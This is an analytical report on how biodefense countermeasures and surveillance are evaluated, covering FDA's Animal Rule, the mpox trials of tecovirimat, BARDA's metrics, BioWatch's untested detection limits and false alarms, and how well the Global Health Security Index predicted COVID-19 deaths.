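Pyridostigmine protected rhesus monkeys, but not rats or mice, against soman, according to the National Research Council's *Animal Models for Assessing Countermeasures to Bioterrorism Agents* (2011). Someone therefore had to judge whether people would respond like the monkeys or like the rodents. Knowing how the drug works helps with that judgment. Soman permanently disables an enzyme that muscles need, and pyridostigmine protects some of the enzyme by temporarily occupying it.

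After approval, the company must tell patients that the evidence of benefit comes only from animals, and FDA can restrict how doctors use the product. The company's application must also include a plan to study the product in people if an emergency makes that feasible and ethical, which for a smallpox drug would require a smallpox outbreak.

### How researchers choose a human dose

Researchers cannot simply scale up an animal's dose by body weight, because species absorb and break down drugs at different rates. They usually match the concentration in the blood instead. They find a dose that protects infected animals and measure the concentration it produces. Then they give healthy volunteers different doses to find one that produces at least the same concentration. For a drug that people take regularly, the average concentration is

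C = (F × D) ÷ (CL × τ)

where D is the size of each dose, F is the share of it that reaches the blood, CL is the volume of blood the body clears of the drug each hour, and τ is the number of hours between doses.

Suppose infected monkeys survive on 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, which produces an average concentration of 0.6 milligrams per liter. Volunteers absorb half of each dose and clear 20 liters of blood an hour. If they take the drug every 12 hours, each dose should be

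D = (0.6 × 20 × 12) ÷ 0.5 = 288 milligrams

or 576 milligrams a day. Scaling by weight would have given a 70-kilogram person 700.

This method assumes that a concentration that protects monkeys will also protect people, and that sick patients absorb the drug as well as healthy volunteers do. Nobody can check the second assumption until there are patients.

### The record since 2002

In its first nine years, the Animal Rule led to only two approvals: pyridostigmine in 2003 and Cyanokit, a cyanide antidote, in 2006. Neither drug was new. American doctors had used pyridostigmine for a muscle disease since 1955, and France had approved Cyanokit's active ingredient in 1996. The US government spent an estimated $54 billion on civilian defenses against such threats from 2001 to 2010. Aebersold, a former FDA employee, cited a 2008 estimate that more than 85% of countermeasures in development would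 fail, and thought such products were inherently hard to make and test.

Approvals then became more frequent. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) counted 16 approved products by April 2022, 14 of them from the previous ten years. Developers told GAO that at first they had not known what evidence FDA wanted. Each approval gave later applicants an example to follow, FDA published detailed guidance in 2015, and government agencies paid for better animal studies. However, GAO interviewed only developers that had won approval, and those that gave up might have described the process differently.

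FDA has since approved an anthrax vaccine, Cyfendus, and an extended-release version of pyridostigmine, which brings the total to 18:

| Threat | Products approved under the Animal Rule |
|---|---|
| Anthrax | 5 |
| Radiation sickness | 4 |
| Plague | 3 |
| Smallpox | 2 |
| Nerve gas (soman) | 2 |
| Cyanide | 1 |
| Botulism | 1 |

Many of these are existing drugs with a new use. The three plague drugs are common antibiotics, and doctors already gave the four radiation drugs to other patients to raise their blood cell counts. Such drugs have a long record of safety in people, and there is also plenty of evidence that the antibiotics kill bacteria in people. A new drug for a disease that no longer exists depends much more on animal evidence.

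FDA also runs a program to certify animal models, meaning a particular species infected in a particular way, so that several companies can use the same one. By April 2022, eleven years after the program began, FDA had certified one model, macaques with pneumonic tularemia, a bacterial lung disease. FDA's list of Animal Rule approvals includes no products for tularemia. Certification is voluntary and takes a lot of work, and many developers told GAO that they had managed without it, so the number of certified models is a poor measure of how well the Animal Rule is working.

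### Tecovirimat in monkeys and in people

Tecovirimat (TPOXX) is an antiviral drug that FDA approved for smallpox in July 2018. It blocks a protein that smallpox and related viruses need to spread from cell to cell. According to the review *From neglected to notoriety*, the evidence was mainly four studies in monkeys, along with safety data from 359 healthy adults.

The researchers infected the monkeys with the mpox virus. According to the European Medicines Agency, 83% of the monkeys survived when treatment began four days after infection, and 50% survived when it began after six days. All the untreated monkeys died. European regulators approved the drug for mpox as well as smallpox.

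When mpox spread around the world in 2022, American doctors gave tecovirimat to more than 7,000 people outside any trial, according to CUIMC News' *An Antiviral Drug for Smallpox Didn’t Help Patients with Mpox. What’s Next?*. Most mpox patients recover without treatment, so doctors could not tell from these patients' recoveries whether the drug had helped.

Two large trials tested tecovirimat in people with mpox. *Tecovirimat for Clade I MPXV Infection in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (Ali, Alonga and colleagues, 2025) reported PALM007, a trial in patients with the more severe type of mpox. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reported STOMP, an international trial in adults with the type that spread in 2022. Both trials randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which.

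| | PALM007 | STOMP |
|---|---|---|
| Type of mpox | Clade I | Clade II |
| Patients given tecovirimat | 295 | 275 |
| Patients given placebo | 302 | 137 |
| Healing with tecovirimat | Median of 7 days | 83% by day 29 |
| Healing with placebo | Median of 8 days | 84% by day 29 |
| Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | 1.13 (0.97–1.31) | 0.98 (0.74–1.31) |

The hazard ratio compares how quickly the two groups healed, and a ratio above 1 favors the drug. Both confidence intervals include 1, so neither trial showed that tecovirimat speeds healing. Tecovirimat also did not clear the virus faster in either trial, and it did not reduce severe pain in STOMP. *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* describes two more placebo-controlled trials, UNITY and PLATINUM-UK, which also found no benefit.

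In March 2026 EMA recommended that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox but left the drug's European approval for smallpox in place, according to EMA's *Tecovirimat SIGA*.

### What the mpox trials mean for smallpox

Jason Zucker, who co-led STOMP, told CUIMC News that there is now "no reason to think [tecovirimat] would work for smallpox". The mpox and smallpox viruses reproduce in much the same way, and scientists had expected the drug to work against the whole family. The monkey studies strengthen this argument because they used the mpox virus. Anyone who expects tecovirimat to work in smallpox patients has to assume that the monkey results carry over to both another species and another virus. The trials in people with mpox changed only the species, and they found no benefit.

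The dose may have been part of the problem. In PALM007, patients had less of the drug in their blood than studies of healthy people had predicted, according to CIDRAP's *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients*. In 35% of them, the level between doses fell below the minimum researchers thought effective. But patients with higher levels did not heal faster, so a larger dose might not have helped. Timothy Wilkin, who chaired STOMP, wrote in a commentary on PALM007 that researchers should find out why the animal and human results differed. He thought that the results were a reason to be cautious about the Animal Rule, but that it might still be the best option.

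EMA kept the smallpox approval because mpox may be a poor test of a smallpox drug. Patients in the mpox trials started treatment an average of six to nine days after their symptoms began, and so even longer after infection. The monkeys did best when treatment started within four days of infection. These timings are not directly comparable, because the researchers injected the virus into the monkeys' veins, but a drug that stops a virus from spreading should work best when given early.

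The trials also mainly measured how fast the rash healed, whereas the monkey studies counted deaths. Only ten patients died in PALM007, five in each group. A rough 95% confidence interval for the drug's effect on the risk of death runs from a 70% reduction to more than a tripling, so the trial provides almost no evidence on whether tecovirimat saves lives. In a smallpox trial of the same size, with a 30% death rate on placebo, about 90 people would die in the placebo group. If the drug halved the risk, about 45 would die in the tecovirimat group, and the difference would be obvious.

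The evidence that late treatment explains the results is slight. In PALM007 the hazard ratio was 1.16 for patients who started treatment within seven days of first symptoms and 1.00 for those who started later. That pattern fits the explanation, and the review *Monkeypox Virus* treats such secondary results as a sign of possible benefit. But both confidence intervals include 1 and overlap heavily, so the difference could easily be chance.

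Late treatment would also be a problem in a smallpox outbreak. After a surprise attack, the first patients would see a doctor only once they were ill. If tecovirimat works only in the first days after infection, it could help people who know they have been exposed but would do little for those first patients. The FDA approved it to treat smallpox, so this explanation supports only part of its intended use.

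How much the trials should lower confidence in tecovirimat depends on how likely they were to fail even if the drug works against smallpox. Suppose an evaluator was 70% confident beforehand that the drug works, and thinks the trials were 95% likely to fail if it does not. If mpox is such a poor test that the trials were 80% likely to fail even if the drug works, the evaluator's confidence should fall only to 66%. If mpox is a good test and that chance was 10%, confidence should fall to 20%. The monkey studies used the same virus as the trials, so 80% looks too high. But the trials could not measure an effect on deaths, so 10% looks too low.

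Wilkin suggested studying brincidofovir, possibly combined with tecovirimat. The FDA approved brincidofovir for smallpox in 2021, also under the Animal Rule, so both US-approved smallpox drugs depend on animal evidence.

The mpox outbreak also showed how hard it is to study a drug during an emergency. STOMP ran from September 2022 to October 2024, according to CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*. Wilkin called it "a banner study for its speed of startup" in EATG's *NIH study finds tecovirimat was safe but did not improve mpox resolution*, yet it began about a month after US cases peaked. Zucker thought the answer would have come sooner if the 7,000 people who received the drug outside a trial had joined one. A company that does the required field study of a smallpox drug could easily get its results after the outbreak is over.

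### What BARDA counts as success

BARDA's most prominent measure is the number of times FDA has approved, licensed or cleared a product that BARDA supported. In 2020 BARDA celebrated 56 such decisions under the slogan "Saving Lives, Protecting Americans". By April 2025 the figure on its website was 101. This count measures outputs rather than the outcome that the slogan describes.

The 101 approvals rest on very different kinds of evidence. GAO's 2022 list includes only 11 BARDA-funded products that FDA had approved on animal evidence, so most of the 101 must have been approved by other routes. An influenza vaccine tested in large human trials and an anthrax drug whose efficacy has been tested only in animals each add one to the total. The total also does not fall when later evidence is disappointing. Tecovirimat, approved in 2018, still counts after the mpox trials because FDA has not withdrawn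 its approval.

The count also does not show what would have happened without BARDA. Of the five products on GAO's list that BARDA did not fund, two predate the agency and the other three are the plague antibiotics, which already had a large market. BARDA's money probably made the most difference for drugs such as the anthrax antitoxins, which hardly anyone would buy in normal times. The radiation drugs were already available, and doctors could have tried them after a nuclear accident without a new approval. BARDA paid for evidence that they would help and for an official dose, which is valuable but a smaller change than a new drug.

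The government also reports what is in the stockpile. Unlike an approval, these reports show that a product exists in quantity, but not that it works. Aebersold noted in 2011 that several drugs were in the stockpile before FDA had approved them. In January 2022 GAO added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk government programs, partly because of how the department managed the stockpile.

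A more useful figure for tecovirimat would be the number of people who could receive it within four days of infection. This would depend on how quickly doctors recognized the outbreak and how quickly the states could distribute the drug, neither of which BARDA controls.

### The 2025 decision to end mRNA projects

On August 5, 2025, the US health department, HHS, announced that BARDA would wind down its mRNA vaccine development. These vaccines give the body's cells genetic instructions for making a piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognize it. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. HHS ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed mRNA work from several other contracts, and rejected or canceled proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur. It let some projects in their final stages finish. BARDA had already lost a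 Moderna project for an H5N1 bird flu vaccine in May, according to CIDRAP's *HHS scraps further work on life-saving mRNA vaccine platform*.

Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He wanted vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. HHS said it would favor technologies with stronger safety records, such as vaccines made from whole viruses.

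Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* reported that scientists called the department's claims about safety and effectiveness factually incorrect. The mRNA vaccines saved millions of lives during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their protection against infection fades, but they protect better against severe illness and death, which matter more in a pandemic. Mutation is also a problem for older vaccine technologies, and manufacturers update conventional flu vaccines every year.

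A Danish study of more than a million people who had received the latest mRNA COVID booster looked for 29 possible side effects and found no statistically significant increase in any of them. *RFK Jr.’s Cancellation of mRNA Vaccine Research is Even Worse*, an opinion column in Greater Diversity News, criticized HHS for leaving the study out of its evidence. The study had appeared only eight days before the announcement, so its omission is weak evidence of selective reporting, but the column also said that HHS had left out other well-researched studies.

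The critics' main argument about preparedness was that no vaccine technology other than mRNA can respond quickly enough to a new threat, as experts said in Michigan Public's *Public health experts dismayed by RFK Jr.'s defunding of mRNA vaccine research* (2025). Rick Bright, who ran BARDA during the first Trump administration, called it irresponsible to move the money to older methods. If new infections double every week, a four-week delay means the vaccine arrives when weekly infections are 16 times as high.

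Kennedy judged mRNA vaccines by how well they prevent infection with viruses that are already widespread, while Bright and other critics of HHS judged them by how soon they could be ready for a new virus. Speed is closer to BARDA's purpose, but HHS did not estimate in its announcement how long a whole-virus vaccine would take in a pandemic. Canceling the projects will not reduce BARDA's count of past approvals, and the resulting delay could cause deaths only if there is another pandemic.

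## BioWatch, the US system for detecting a biological attack

Drugs and vaccines are most useful after a biological attack if officials learn of it before many people fall ill. BioWatch is a network of air samplers meant to give that warning. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adapted existing air-monitoring equipment to place the first samplers in 20 metropolitan areas in 2003, within 80 days of the president announcing the program. In 2005 it expanded the network to more than 30 areas and put some samplers indoors. BioWatch had about 600 samplers and cost nearly $87 million in fiscal year 2015, according to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015).

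### From air filter to alarm

Each sampler draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours. A worker then delivers the filter to a public health laboratory, which can take 4 hours, and testing takes up to 8 more. Officials get a result 12 to 36 hours after a germ reaches the filter, depending on when in the 24-hour period it arrived.

The laboratory uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen segments of DNA until there is enough to detect. Technicians first run one test for each of five dangerous germs. If a test is positive, they run several more for other segments of the same germ's DNA. If those are positive too, the laboratory declares a BioWatch Actionable Result, or BAR.

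A BAR means the filter held DNA matching one of the five germs. It does not show whether the germ was alive or how it got into the air. A local committee of health officials and emergency services works with DHS to decide whether the public is in danger and what to do.

### Tests in place of an attack

Nobody can release live anthrax over a city to see whether the samplers detect it, and no known attack has done so. In 2015 there was not even a test chamber that could safely hold both a BioWatch sampler and live germs, although one was under construction at Dugway Proving Ground. DHS relied mainly on four substitute tests:

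| Test | What it measured | Stand-in for an attack | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dugway, 2013 | Lowest concentration the whole system could detect | Killed forms of four of the five germs, in a chamber | No smoke, dust or pollution; no check for decay on the filter |
| Dugway, 2013 | Losses when technicians wash the filter and extract DNA | Killed forms of four germs | Only part of the system |
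| Edgewood Chemical Biological Center, 2010 | Share of particles that the filter caught and technicians recovered | A substitute for anthrax, and synthetic particles | Only part of the system; a substitute for only one germ |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, several years | Whether PCR detected the right DNA and ignored other DNA | DNA samples, with nothing in the air | Only part of the system; only the organisms tested |

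Navy testers also released a substitute for one of the germs outdoors, and BioWatch detected it. But they did not vary the concentration systematically, so the trial could not show the smallest amount of the germ BioWatch can detect. The substitute also required a different PCR test from the one laboratories use for the real germ.

Some of these gaps were avoidable. In 2004, a National Research Council committee recommended testing such systems with killed strains of close relatives of the germs, which testers can use in more realistic settings. GAO found that the Dugway test of the whole system did not use these strains.

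Even a perfect test of one sampler would not show how likely the network is to detect an attack. If a cloud of germs passes over three samplers, and each has an independent 50% chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If the cloud passes between samplers, the chance is zero, however sensitive they are. Estimating the network's chance of detection therefore requires a model of where attackers might release the germs and how the wind would spread them.

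### What the models left out

DHS officials told GAO that BioWatch could detect any attack large enough to make 10,000 people ill. The anthrax letters of 2001, which led to the program, made 22 people ill. The officials said computer models supported their claim, but none of the models was designed to test it.

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories and elsewhere simulated attacks on imaginary networks of samplers, using a range of sensitivities and putting every sampler in the best possible place. The simulations help in choosing between a few sensitive samplers and many cheaper ones, but they do not show what the existing network can detect. Other models, which DHS used to decide where to put samplers, included a measured sensitivity for only one of the five germs, taken from a 2004 test of an earlier version of the system.

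The siting models also used a measure that can make a network look better than it is at meeting DHS's goal. The "fraction of population protected" is roughly the share of simulated attacks that the network detects, weighted by how many people each attack infects. Suppose eight simulated attacks infect 12,000 people each and two infect 200,000 each. If the network detects both of the larger attacks but only two of the smaller ones, the fraction protected is 85%, even though the network missed six attacks that each exceed 10,000 casualties.

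DHS argued that a public health program should give more weight to larger attacks, which is reasonable. But a reader who saw only the 85% figure could not tell that the network would miss most attacks of the kind DHS said it could detect.

The models also depend on how many anthrax spores it takes to infect a person, which researchers estimate from studies of monkeys and other primates. If people are easier to infect than the models assume, a smaller release could make 10,000 people ill, and BioWatch would be less likely to detect it. The modelers used a single estimate for each germ, so their results did not reflect this uncertainty.

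### The missing requirement

The National Academies reviewed BioWatch in response to questions from Congress. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011) compared using the samplers to discover an attack with relying on doctors and health departments to notice unusual illness. The reviewers questioned whether BioWatch could detect attacks and whether its positive results were reliable, and said DHS had deployed it too quickly to test it properly. They noted that nobody knew how likely a large biological attack was, and recommended linking BioWatch more closely to ordinary disease surveillance.

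Between December 2013 and October 2015, GAO auditors read the test reports and modeling studies, interviewed DHS officials and laboratory scientists, visited Dugway and consulted outside experts. They concluded that DHS could not say with any defined level of certainty what size or type of attack BioWatch could reliably detect.

The main reason was that DHS had never set a performance requirement, meaning a figure the system must reach to do its job. Suppose the Dugway test had found that a sampler reliably detects 100 spores per liter of air. That would be sensitive enough if an attack that made 10,000 people ill would put 500 spores per liter at the nearest samplers, but not if it would put 20. Without a requirement, DHS could not tell whether its test results were good enough to meet its goal.

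DHS could have set a requirement without waiting for an attack or releasing any germs. NASA set one for DART before the impact. The 73-second threshold was low, but anyone could check whether NASA had met it.

Deploying BioWatch without a requirement in 2003 was understandable, because the anthrax letters were recent and officials thought an imperfect detector was better than none. Still having no requirement twelve years later is harder to defend, since DHS was then considering upgrades and some of the equipment was about to wear out.

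GAO recommended that DHS stop pursuing upgrades until it had set requirements, tested BioWatch against them and fully described the remaining uncertainty. DHS agreed to the recommendations but disputed the criticism, saying that the fraction of population protected already linked the test results to attacks. When GAO asked how a particular value of that fraction would show which attacks BioWatch could detect, officials declined to explain.

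DHS also wrote that its existing test results would "provide the baseline performance requirements for any future technological improvements". The current system meets any requirement based on its own test results, even if it performs too poorly to detect a large attack.

GAO's review had limits too. Much of the siting work was unpublished, so the auditors saw only examples and relied on officials' descriptions of the rest. They also did not assess whether BioWatch deters attackers. It might do so even if it works badly, as long as attackers do not know about its flaws.

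### 149 positives and no attacks

From 2003 through 2014, laboratories declared 149 BARs, and none involved an attack or a threat to public health. All came from tests for two bacteria, *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularemia, and *Brucella*. Most came from the *Francisella* tests, and scientists attributed these to a harmless relative that lives naturally in the environment. Experts told GAO that before BioWatch, nobody had reason to find out how common such relatives were.

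Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and others called the BARs false positives, and the public radio station WUSF (2015) reported "dozens of false alarms". In its reply to GAO, DHS instead claimed "proven operational success in the detection of airborne biological organisms of public concern".

DHS was partly right, since the filters caught bacteria and the laboratories found their DNA, which shows that the equipment can work on city air. But a harmless relative of *Francisella* is not an organism of public concern. The BARs are also weak evidence of sensitivity, because nobody knew how much of the bacterium was in the air or how often BioWatch had missed it.

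BioWatch rarely produces a false positive on any one filter. If 600 samplers each produce one filter a day, laboratories test about 219,000 a year, so even the 31 BARs in 2007, the highest annual total, amounted to about one for every 7,000 filters. But attacks are far rarer than false positives. If there is a 1% chance of an attack each year and BioWatch would detect half of them, it would detect one attack every 200 years on average. At the average rate of 12 BARs a year, it would also produce about 2,500 false positives in that time. Officials would therefore have good reason to doubt a single BAR, although a large attack would probably set off several samplers at once.

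DHS stopped testing for *Brucella* in 2008, after CDC moved it to a lower threat category. In 2011 and 2012, DHS adopted stricter criteria for a positive result and new tests that could distinguish harmful *Francisella* from its harmless relatives. The number of BARs fell from 23 in 2010 to 5 in 2012, and there were none in 2013 or 2014. GAO thought the changes might explain the decline but did not check, and noted that the numbers had varied widely before without explanation.

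One of the changes, the stricter criteria for a positive result, could also have made BioWatch more likely to miss an attack. It allowed fewer rounds of DNA copying before technicians called a result negative. Each round roughly doubles the DNA, so with three fewer rounds, a sample must contain about eight times as much DNA to count as positive. A detector that could detect nothing would also have had no false positives in 2013 and 2014, so their absence alone does not show that BioWatch had improved.

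### The cancellation of Generation 3

DHS began work in 2003 on an automated replacement, Generation 3, whose samplers would themselves test the air every four to six hours and send the results electronically. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2012) found that DHS approved the purchase in October 2009 without first making sure it was justified.

Unlike the existing system, Generation 3 had a sensitivity requirement. DHS initially based this requirement on what the technology could do, because it lacked the tools to work out how sensitive the system had to be to detect an attack. DHS later revised the requirement using Sandia's models, but GAO still found no clear link between the requirement and attacks causing 10,000 casualties.

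DHS tested two competing machines in 2010 and 2011. One failed to meet the program's requirements and did not complete the tests. Machines also broke down during field trials, which testers blamed on exhaust from a nearby highway and metal dust from train brakes.

Whether faster detection saves lives depends on the germ and on what happens after the alarm, though DHS told GAO that "each hour gained in detection translates into lives saved". In Sandia's models, a 4-hour detector was hardly better than a 36-hour one against a germ that takes more than seven days to cause symptoms. In another modeling study that GAO cited, more people died when detection took two days and distributing medicine took ten than when detection took five days and distribution took two. A city could therefore increase deaths if it paid for faster detection by cutting its capacity to distribute medicine.

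The expected savings were also doubtful. DHS estimated that an automated network would cost $96 million a year to run, not counting the purchase of the machines, compared with $85 million for the existing one. DHS could show a saving only by comparing the new network with a version of the old one that tested the air three times a day, which would cost $205 million a year.

In April 2014 DHS canceled Generation 3, after an outside analysis did not show that the benefits would justify the cost. Chris Currie of GAO told Federal News Network that information about what the remaining system could detect was "actually pretty limited".

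### Two more attempts to improve BioWatch

DHS next tried to improve BioWatch with existing technology, although GAO had advised it to first establish what the current system could do. It ended that upgrade effort in 2018, after a demonstration and a study of alternatives. In 2019 it began a program to replace BioWatch entirely, called Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21). BD21 was to combine sensors that monitor the air with an algorithm that learns what is normal at a site and flags anything unusual.

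GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) found that DHS had not yet chosen the technologies for BD21, its planned replacement for BioWatch. Pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce the same kind of sensor signal as a dangerous germ. DHS hoped that an algorithm would filter out these false alarms, but nobody had developed one to detect biological attacks in a civilian city. GAO also found that DHS's guide to assessing whether technology was ready did not explain in detail how to keep the assessors independent.

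DHS ended BD21 in March 2024, after tests and other assessments found that the technology was not mature enough. GAO closed its main 2015 recommendation, on setting requirements and testing the existing system against them, as "not implemented". But it credited DHS with testing both later projects more realistically at an early stage. DHS abandoned both projects before it had bought a new network, which was an improvement on 2003.

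### BioWatch in 2026

Mauroni (2026) reports in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* that BioWatch still monitors more than 30 cities. He criticizes a New York Times article that said DHS had never significantly updated the system and that modernization efforts had failed for lack of money. He agrees that Congress withheld funds, but adds that DHS could not properly evaluate what companies offered and failed to persuade Congress that it needed better detectors. In its own explanations to GAO, DHS put more weight on immature technology and poor value for money.

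Mauroni also suggests that BioWatch has survived because nobody wanted to be blamed for shutting down a flawed system that might have detected a later attack. Officials who keep it running take less of a risk, since its failure would become obvious only in an attack.

In September 2026 Julie Brewer, a senior official in the DHS science directorate, promised "large investments" in biosurveillance, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*. DHS already tests about 16 detection technologies side by side in boxes in the New York subway and may add test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle.

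In November DHS chose eight finalists in a prize competition worth nearly $1 million, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026). DHS wants algorithms that can search all the genetic material in an environmental sample for threats, including ones nobody has seen before. These would fill a gap in BioWatch, which can find only the germs that its PCR tests target.

Setting a performance requirement for detecting unknown germs is harder than setting one for anthrax, but it is possible. Testers could take ordinary city samples, add organisms that are new to the algorithm, and measure how many it flags and how often it raises a false alarm. DHS would have to decide beforehand what scores would be good enough.

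## Pandemic preparedness scores and the test of COVID-19

BioWatch is one small part of a country's defenses against disease. Some organizations try to score all of those defenses together, from laboratories and hospital beds to emergency plans. One of these scores, the Global Health Security Index, first appeared in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 began to spread around the world. Researchers could then test the index by comparing countries' scores with the number of people who died.

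Early COVID-19 results looked very bad for the index. It had ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, but Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Explaining covid-19 performance* that both countries had done "spectacularly badly". Better data later improved the index's record, but researchers still disagree about whether it measures preparedness or mainly wealth and good government.

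### How the scores work

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, developed the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the research company Economist Impact. Rose, Paterra and colleagues describe the method in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*. Economist Impact answers 140 questions about each of 195 countries, using only public information. It combines the answers into 85 subindicators, 34 indicators, six categories and an overall score from 0 to 100.

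| Category | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Immunization, laboratory safety, antibiotic resistance |
| Detection and reporting | Laboratories, disease surveillance, trained epidemiologists |
| Rapid response | Emergency plans, exercises, communication with the public |
| Health system | Hospital capacity, infection control |
| Compliance with international norms | Cross-border agreements, financing |
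| Risk environment | Government effectiveness, public confidence, infrastructure |

Each indicator has a weight within its category. In the prevention category, the weights range from 14.4% for oversight of research that could be misused to 19.5% for immunization, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*. A country that raised its immunization score from 50 to 100 would gain almost 10 points for prevention and, if prevention made up a sixth of the overall score, between one and two points overall. The weights had to be based on judgment, because nobody had data on how many deaths each capacity would prevent in a pandemic.

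The average score in 2019 was 40.2, and the 60 high-income countries averaged only 51.9. The index correctly concluded that no country was fully prepared. Later criticism was about its ranking of countries.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has its own voluntary assessment, the Joint External Evaluation. National officials rate their country's capacities, and then a team of outside experts visits and agrees with them on a score from 1 to 5 for each. WHO uses the results to find gaps that governments and donors can fill, and does not rank countries. The evaluation has no equivalent of the index's risk environment category.

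The visiting experts can see unpublished plans, but they negotiate the scores with the government they are assessing. Economist Impact is independent of governments, but it can miss capacities that nobody has written about and may give credit for a plan that exists only on paper.

The two give similar results in practice. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, published in 2020, found a correlation of 0.82 between them. A correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to +1 and is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

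### Early comparisons with reported deaths

If the scores measured protection, countries with higher scores should have had fewer deaths, and the correlation (r) should have been negative. The same 2020 paper compared both scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020. It found that r was +0.31 for the index and +0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation. Baum and colleagues found that r for the index was +0.35 by October 19, 2020. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 12% of the variation between countries, but countries with higher scores tended to have more reported deaths.

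Baum and colleagues proposed ten reasons why the Global Health Security Index did not predict how well countries responded to COVID-19. New Zealand ranked 35th and Vietnam 50th, yet both had kept deaths low. They thought the index neglected political leadership, geography, social security and the strength of community organizations, among other things. It also did not measure whether a government would use the capacities it had. The United States, for example, scored well for training epidemiologists, but political interference stopped the CDC from applying its science.

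These are good reasons to expect a weak correlation, but most of them do not explain a reversed one. If an index leaves out something important, such as leadership, its predictions should get worse. Higher-scoring countries would have more deaths only if the missing factor both increased deaths and was more common in those countries.

Timing was one such factor. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) studied the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. The scores had not changed, so the early result probably depended on where the virus arrived first. Well-connected countries tend to be rich and to score highly, and they had less time to prepare.

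### How age and missing deaths can reverse a correlation

Two other factors matter more in a worldwide comparison. Rich countries tend to have higher scores and older populations, and COVID-19 is far more dangerous to the old. They also count their dead more completely. An invented example shows how much difference this can make:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness score | 80 | 50 | 20 |
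| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Risk of death for people over 65 | 1% | 1.4% | 2% |
| Risk of death for everyone else | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Actual deaths per 100,000 people | 240 | 203 | 176 |
| Share of deaths reported | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Reported deaths per 100,000 people | 216 | 102 | 18 |

A person in country A is half as likely to die as a person of the same age in country C. But A reports 12 times as many deaths per person, and the correlation between preparedness scores and reported deaths is almost +1.

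Counting the missing deaths is not enough to fix this. Country A still has the most deaths, 240 per 100,000 against 176 in C, because it has five times the share of old people. Researchers also have to adjust for age. One way is to calculate how many people would have died in each country if its residents had faced the same risks as people of their age in a reference country:

comparative mortality ratio = actual deaths ÷ Σ (reference death rate at each age × number of people of that age)

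With A as the reference, the expected deaths in C are 4,000 × 1% + 96,000 × 0.05%, or 88 per 100,000. The actual number is 176, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 2. The ratio is 1.4 for B and 1 for A. The correlation between scores and ratios is almost −1, the opposite of the pattern in reported deaths.

Under-reporting on this scale does happen. A study in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count.

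### The reanalysis with excess deaths

Instead of reported COVID-19 deaths, researchers used excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the normal number for the period. It includes COVID-19 deaths that doctors missed and deaths from other causes when hospitals were full.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, compared the index with the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. Before they adjusted for age, the correlation (r) was +0.11, which could easily be chance. They then adjusted for age by calculating comparative mortality ratios, with the United States as the reference country, and r became −0.39. Using any of 21 other countries as the reference gave nearly the same ratios.

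The link remained after adjustment for national income. A score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, and the world average ratio was 1.79. Even after the adjustment for age, the United States had only the 41st lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

Ledesma and colleagues concluded that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths, but in their own checks, the link between the overall score and deaths disappeared when they replaced IHME's estimates with those of WHO or The Economist. The three sets of estimates differ most for countries with low scores, where IHME's figures are generally two to three times WHO's. Many of these countries do not register deaths reliably, so all three groups use statistical models to fill the gaps.

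Ledesma and colleagues prefer IHME's figures because they depend less on official COVID-19 counts. This is reasonable, since those counts are least accurate where scores are low. But if the model behind the figures predicts deaths partly from a country's wealth or quality of health care, it will tend to give higher death estimates for countries with low scores, and some of the correlation will come from the model. Better death records in poor countries would help settle the question, but another analysis of the same estimates would not.

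Three of the eight authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index, but the team reported the checks that went against its findings.

The result for a single indicator can also depend on which other variables the analysis includes. In Ledesma and colleagues' study, countries with less political and security risk had lower mortality ratios (r = −0.57). Rose and colleagues, a group that also included people from the organizations behind the index, analyzed up to 128 countries and found instead that less political risk went with more excess deaths. They had also adjusted for corruption and social cohesion, which overlap with political risk, so the two studies estimated different relationships.

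Rose and colleagues also chose which indicators to keep partly by how closely each was related to excess deaths. This makes the remaining indicators look more reliable than they are. They warned that researchers would have to repeat the selection for other health emergencies.

### Islands and non-islands

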